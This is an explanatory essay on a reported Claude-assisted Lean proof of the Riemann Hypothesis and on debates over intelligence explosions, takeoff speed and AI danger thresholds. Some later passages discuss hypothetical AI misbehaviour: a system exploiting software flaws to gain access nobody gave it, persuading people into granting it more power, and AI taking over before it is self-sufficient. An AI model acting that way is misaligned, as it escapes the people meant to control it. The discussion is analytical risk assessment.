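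The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked the proof. They needed a correct statement of the hypothesis in Lean, and used the one already in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code and got identical results. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, since a valid proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Finally, several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared full confidence that it was correct.

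Individual mathematicians ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the proof could now be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

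Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize only after a solution has been published in an eligible outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

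### What Alpöge contributed

The checks can't show who contributed which ideas. Nearly everything known about that comes from Alpöge's note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work toward the full problem that resembled it. There he and Claude considered replacing the missing technique with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

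From that point, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had developed and that his description of them might make no sense. In a New York Times report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison is fair, except that Alpöge was unsure of the last part of the work.

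There is some evidence that human guidance mattered. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but improved a related result. By November the company had a newer internal model, Alpöge had spent about six weeks guiding the work, and OpenAI had published a result on 6 October that he uses as the start of his timeline of the proof. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each of these contributed. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, which relays a Washington Post report, adds that the amount of computing power was also unclear.

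Alpöge also has an obvious conflict of interest, because he works for Anthropic and announced the proof in the week the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation for it. Strangers have checked the proof, so the conflict doesn't affect whether it is correct, but it is a reason to treat his account of how credit should be divided as one participant's impression. The often repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version of the proof also deserves caution, because Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it.

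On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, partly because he didn't trust AI systems to credit his ideas. His 940-page manuscript takes a completely different approach. Masullo says it is not fit to submit, but his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, finds it credible and sees no major gaps.

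If Masullo's argument holds up, people will no longer be able to say that the problem was beyond any human mathematician. Claude and Alpöge would still have been far faster, taking six weeks rather than twelve years, though Alpöge had also studied related questions before. If the argument fails, the case that the machine did something no person could do will be stronger, but Alpöge will still have contributed to the proof.

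Some critics deny that the Lean code serves the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release an argument he didn't fully understand. These complaints don't cast doubt on the result, but they show that "as good as a mathematician" can be measured in at least two ways, by settling whether statements are true and by explaining why. On the evidence of November, Claude had done extraordinarily well on the first, while the second was unfinished. Alpöge expected people to greatly simplify the argument soon.

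### A problem named in advance

Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for a resolution was 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. In the weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year.

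In 2024 Sutherland, who later helped to verify the machine proof, said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the canary in the coal mine. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could reach it.

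Another frequently cited precedent is weaker. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. He needed a very hard problem to illustrate the danger of giving a powerful system an open-ended goal. The example doesn't imply that a system able to solve this problem must be dangerous, and Claude solved it without taking control of anything.

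Predictions are harder to dismiss as reactions to the news, but they can still be wrong. In 1979 Hofstadter named chess as a sign of general intelligence, but Deep Blue turned out to have no wider intelligence. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a language model that also does many other kinds of work, but it is much less clear that the ability which produced this proof extends as far. Mathematics suits a machine unusually well, because Lean can check immediately whether a step is valid. Yudkowsky limits his claim to anything that can definitely be tested, although he thinks this includes making better AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

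One reply to the alarm was that if the Riemann hypothesis was solved sooner than expected, it may have been easier than expected. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, dismisses this as wishful thinking and quotes Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, who granted the point but said that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be too. Soares is right that the reply offers little comfort, but it does weaken the argument that a machine is generally intelligent because it solved a famously hard problem, since the problem's reputation came from how hard people had found it.

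### Musk and LeCun

Musk drew the largest conclusion from the proof, calling it a feat of superintelligence. On 22 November he declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and technological change accelerates. El Cronista notes that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post. Seven weeks earlier, before the proof, he had already urged people to call AI superintelligence, according to Vedomosti's *Маск призвал называть ИИ суперинтеллектом* (2026).

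Musk's own forecasts fit poorly with the announcement. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which implies that it couldn't yet. A superintelligence, as usually defined, should already be able to do all digital work. Musk may have been using a lower standard, but he didn't say what it was.

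There is a stronger case for his claim than the one he made. For 167 years the best mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis more than any other, and a machine supplied the steps that its human partner could not. OpenAI had also released more than 700 mathematical results in October, so the proof was not an isolated success. If anyone had asked in 2020 what a superintelligent machine would do first, proving the hypothesis would have been a reasonable answer. The best objection is that superintelligence, as usually defined, requires such performance in nearly every field, and this was one field, with a skilled person choosing the direction. A claim of superhuman ability in mathematics would be much easier to defend.

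LeCun's reply about driving and robots is good evidence against superintelligence if the definition includes physical skills. But many definitions leave these out, and a defender of Musk could adopt one of them. The driving example is also open to challenge. NDTV quotes a reader who objected that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, whatever "level 5" means. Waymo, which runs a self-driving taxi service, has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The company's own research isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the cars are now limited more by where they can drive than by how well they drive in those areas.

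His point about learning is stronger, because by his account Musk's company has billions of hours of driving data, compared with a teenager's 20 hours of practice. Counting the teenager's first 17 years as training adds only about 100,000 waking hours, which is still at least ten thousand times less than billions. A defender could also count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind human sight and movement, but nobody knows how to convert those into hours of practice.

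Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 complicates this argument too. On most levels it worked out an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than the median person, so at least one system can learn some new things quickly after its very expensive training. LeCun would presumably answer that a simulated game is far simpler than a street or a kitchen. He and Musk could settle part of the dispute by agreeing on whether to count a machine's training before it attempts a task, and whether to count the childhood of the person it is compared with.

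Later in November, Musk again wrote about this as something still to come. According to sia.ru's *Маск*, he said that AI and robots would far surpass every kind of human activity, and that the exact timing mattered enormously for investment decisions.

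## Does anything change when AI reaches human level?

Musk took the word "singularity" from writers who gave a reason to expect sudden change after machines surpass people. Their argument is about what would happen once they do, so it can be right even if every claim made in 2026 was premature.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided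 it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the change he expected to the rise of humans. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which is slow, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they did something. Vinge expected machines to bring a similar speedup. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also rejected Good's hope that such a machine would be docile, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

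Neither man put the change at the level of an ordinary adult. Good's argument needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which the median adult can't do. A system that matched the median adult at everything would not start an explosion in this way, but one that designed AI better than people do might, even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as folding laundry. Later versions of the argument often leave out this requirement for design ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe the explosion as a chain of events by which "human-level AI" leads fairly rapidly to far more capable systems.

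Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it (the effort and skill that go into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). People supply the effort at first. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, describes a later "crossover" point, when much of the effort comes from the AI. After that, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one.

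The crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose people contribute a fixed effort H and the AI contributes cI, in proportion to its intelligence I. Intelligence then grows at a rate of (H + cI)/R, where R is recalcitrance, and the crossover comes when cI = H, so that the AI contributes half the effort. If R stays constant, growth becomes exponential. But if R rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements come first, growth settles to a constant rate. Nothing abrupt happens at the crossover in either case. A participant in the reading group's discussion thought Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff was weak because it depended on an enormous increase in effort, and because the other sources of speed Bostrom mentioned, such as unused hardware, could each help only once.

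AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) points out that this feedback could begin well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general, since it only requires skill at tasks such as AI development. It also notes that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. Anyone who expects an explosion therefore needs a reason to think this loop is exceptional.

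### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky gave a different reason to think AI would not stay at human level for long. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end. The last two were almost touching, and the line continued far to the right. He argued that all people have brains of nearly the same design, so the differences between them are tiny compared with the difference between any of them and a chimpanzee. Many readers took this to mean that AI would go from dull to brilliant very quickly. Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

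AI Impacts tested the idea by measuring how long programs took to cross the human range in several skills.

| Skill | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | about 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956, beginner | 1994, world champion | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 21 |
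| Sorting ImageNet photographs | 2012, untrained people | 2015, the better trained annotator | 3 |

The starting dates are rough. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source. The chess range ends in 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating, rather than at Deep Blue's match win, which didn't show that it was the stronger player. Grace (2020) inferred the standard of early checkers programs from accounts of Samuel's demonstrations, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had only informed guesses about early Go programs. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on conversations with people who write programs for the game. Another attempt to answer the question, *AI Performance on Human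 Tasks*, changed direction partly because researchers had compared many programs only with experts.

Even allowing for large errors, AI took decades to cross the human range in the games, so the quick crossing that many people expected didn't happen there. In a smaller example from medicine, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

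ImageNet may be the exception because its human range is so narrow, since nobody spends a lifetime learning to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the range at the median score of five people who tried the task informally, and the top at the score of Karpathy, who had practised on 500 photographs. A chess champion has practised for many years, so the range in games largely reflects differences in training, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing brains. Among people who have all trained hard, the range is narrower, and AlphaGo moved through the top of it so fast that Lee Sedol misjudged the program's strength from games it had played only five months earlier.

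The table also measures how long human researchers took to find good methods. In October 2017, after 40 days of training, a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. It started from random play and crossed the whole human range in a few weeks, but people had first spent decades working out how to build it. Past crossing times therefore can't show how fast machines would improve if they also did the research.

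In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance across the human range, partly "out of youthful idealism". He added that the crossing had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that language models had arguably reached the bottom of the range only in 2024. A system with uneven abilities is hard to place on a single scale, but in mathematics the crossing was fairly quick. In 2023 Marcus and Davis objected that language models didn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers. Two years later, such models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

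### Jumps in other technologies

A sudden change at human level would be less surprising if technologies often advanced in jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings. The team measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled, and ten clearly equalled more than a century. For example, explosives went from about half as strong as TNT by weight to about twice as strong over a thousand years, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

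About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of that size. This is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the team looked for trends that people thought had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show such a jump, though its author suspected this estimate was too high. The two AI trends that Grace reports, for chess and ImageNet, had no substantial jump. Two trends are too few to settle much, but they don't support the view that AI is unusually prone to jumps.

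Smooth progress can still have sudden effects. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, although aeroplanes had been improving since 1903. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liners a few years later, but it couldn't fly far. Aeroplanes could not break the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were much faster, and the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record could jump this much even if the speed and range of aeroplanes improved gradually.

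Grace found the same pattern in long-range missiles. An unpowered missile has to be moving extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first successful one, in 1957, was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone following the trend in rocket speed could have predicted the jump. This is the best historical model for a threshold in AI, because the machine must have a specific ability (crossing an ocean) before its other strengths count.

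### Automating the last part of research

In AI research, the equivalent ability might be to finish the work without people. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI takes over a share f of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. If AI does its share in almost no time and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 1 − f years. The maximum speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − f), a version of Amdahl's law from computer science.

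The second column of the table gives this maximum. In the third, each automated task still takes a tenth of its original time, for example because a person has to check the result. In the last, automated work takes no time, but running experiments on computers, which took up 40% of the original project, can't go any faster.

| Share of people's work automated | No time needed | A tenth of the time needed | 40% of the project is computing |
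|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | no limit | 10 times | 2.5 times |

If the automated share rose by ten percentage points a year, research would be twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. After ten years, when all research was automated, the formula would set no limit on its speed. Almost all the acceleration would come at the end, even though the automated share rose at a constant rate. Since faster research should also produce better AI, the last few percentage points might take much less than a year.

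In the other columns, this ending disappears. With even a little checking, the speed-up can't exceed ten, and automating the last 1% adds almost nothing. Computing is a more serious limit in AI research because developers usually have to train a model to find out if an idea works. That takes chips and time whether a person or a machine had the idea. Good AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, which would reduce the 40%, but nobody knows by how much.

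The formula also assumes that the work stays the same. Automation can create new tasks, such as coordinating thousands of AI agents, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest to do without. But AI might also find a better approach than people would have tried, and the speedup could then exceed 1/(1 − f).

Even in its strongest form, the argument places the threshold at the point where AI research no longer needs people, rather than at human level in general. A system could reach that point and still be very bad at plumbing, or it could match most people at most things and still need researchers to tell it what to study.

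### Christiano's case for gradual change

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on the subject for years, made the standard argument against a sudden jump. He expects that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build AI that is merely very powerful. Many developers want the profits from advanced AI, so they will sell a slightly worse system as soon as it is useful. Each new system will then replace one that was nearly as good.

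AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the worry that a company could make millions of copies of the first AGI overnight. A company can easily copy any software, but the copies usually replace a slightly worse program that everyone already has. Copying can therefore magnify an existing jump in quality but not create one. The speed-up formula is also less alarming from this point of view, because a system that automates 99% of research comes after systems that automate 90% and 95%. By the time research is fully automated, the world has already had some experience of it going ten or twenty times faster.

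Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes more than two decades. No four-year doubling has happened yet, so the prediction remains untested.

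Yudkowsky's side points to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans went to the moon, so a modest improvement seems to have had enormous effects somewhere near human level. AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science, so there was no pressure to produce a series of slightly worse scientists first. AI developers are aiming for useful intelligence and will build the intermediate versions. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them accumulate other people's inventions, rather than to greater individual intelligence.

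Yudkowsky had given better odds than Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Christiano had expected large investments and revenues before transformative AI arrived, and both have come. Neither result settles how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt even Christiano's version. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they give several reasons, besides the comparison with the atomic bomb, to expect no sudden effects.

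Most importantly, a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, sustained for a very long time. They also expect workers to move to tasks that machines haven't taken over, so what machines would have to do to replace them keeps changing. They think a country gains little from building AGI a few months before its rivals, because the benefits depend on how well it uses AI over decades.

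The best reply is that the AI industry, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, is also the quickest to adopt AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by at most a couple of years. AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and could buy or build any suppliers that lag behind. Slow adoption elsewhere might then make the situation more dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to make major decisions far faster than its institutions were designed to.

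Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system can solve specified tasks, and power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. They conclude that people can stay in control of AI however capable it becomes. They expect businesses to supervise AI because mistakes are expensive, and want regulators to strengthen that incentive where necessary.

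The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is good enough at finding software flaws can gain access that nobody gave it, and one that is good enough at persuasion can talk people into giving it more. Competition may also push companies to remove supervision that slows them down. Developers therefore can't choose a system's power independently of what it can do, though this doesn't show that control must fail at any particular level of capability.

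Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a declaration of AGI is "not actionable", meaning that it gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently. A system's effects depend on later decisions about how to use it, so they think people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft was an exception, but only because the two companies had agreed that such a declaration would have consequences. For everyone else, the claim seems right about the word AGI, since a company could apply it to many different systems.

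Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI self-improvement, and that it might have some sudden effects even if adoption is slow, so they want early-warning systems for it. A credible report that AI was rapidly improving itself would be a good reason to act, whether or not the system met anyone's definition of AGI.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic offered something like such a warning system. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for outsiders to be cautious about the figures. The company also checked whether progress had sped up and found no sustained doubling of the pace.

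The speed-up formula helps reconcile these findings. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of about 1.35. Doubling the pace would require a share of 50%. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the supervised work still takes some human time. If the share kept rising as it did between February and August, it would reach 50% in early 2027. Two estimates are a poor basis for a forecast, but they give a rough date by which a clearer effect on the pace of research should appear.

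The company's more famous figure comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where it said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Putting 80% into the formula would overstate the speed-up as fivefold, because writing code is only part of research. If writing code had taken a quarter of researchers' time, automating 80% of it would save a fifth of the total and make research 1.25 times as fast.

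Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Other factors, such as deciding what to build and finding people who wanted it, apparently limited releases and downloads.

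Capabilities have improved faster, but without a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by 16 points in the 21 months to December 2024 and by 25 points in the next 21. This acceleration happened while people were still arguing about whether any of the systems were AGI. In a September 2026 paper reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers wrote that tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

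Adoption has been slower. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of the wider economy. Anthropic's code figure was in the low single digits before February 2025, and its rise since then fits Cotra's picture of the AI industry. An intelligence explosion would need only the AI industry to move quickly at first, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against one.

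### Narrower thresholds

If the important changes depend on particular abilities, people can watch for those abilities. Besides automated AI research and AI that no longer needs people for its energy and chips, Toner suggests watching for AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent mass unemployment. Displaced workers could no longer protect themselves by moving to tasks that machines haven't taken over, because AI could learn those tasks as readily as they could. She also lists AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it even if it is not especially capable. A system could reach any one of these milestones without reaching the others.

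Cotra has worked out one of them in detail, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, together with their robots, power plants and chip factories, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their hardware, mine and refine materials, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

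Cotra chose this milestone because it bears directly on human extinction: AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working too. Her definition depends partly on deployment, since AI might be able to run power stations while people still ran them. She sees this as an advantage because it exposes disagreements about adoption that an argument over the word AGI can hide. But nobody can run the test, and she expects a period when it's unclear how essential the few remaining human workers are. AI could also take over while it still depended on people, in which case self-sufficiency would come too late to serve as a warning.

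AI companies use thresholds that are meant to give earlier warning. In their safety frameworks, they list dangerous capabilities and the precautions they will take when a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The definition doesn't mention general intelligence or the average adult.

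These levels had practical effects on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests. Brockman's remark about the AGI era was about the same model, but it didn't change who could use it.

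Danger levels share some weaknesses with AGI definitions. OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer, so even here it was hard to tell whether a model had reached the level. The companies also write the rules, judge their own models and decide what happens when a model reaches a level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. That commitment had once been the main consequence of reaching one of its levels.
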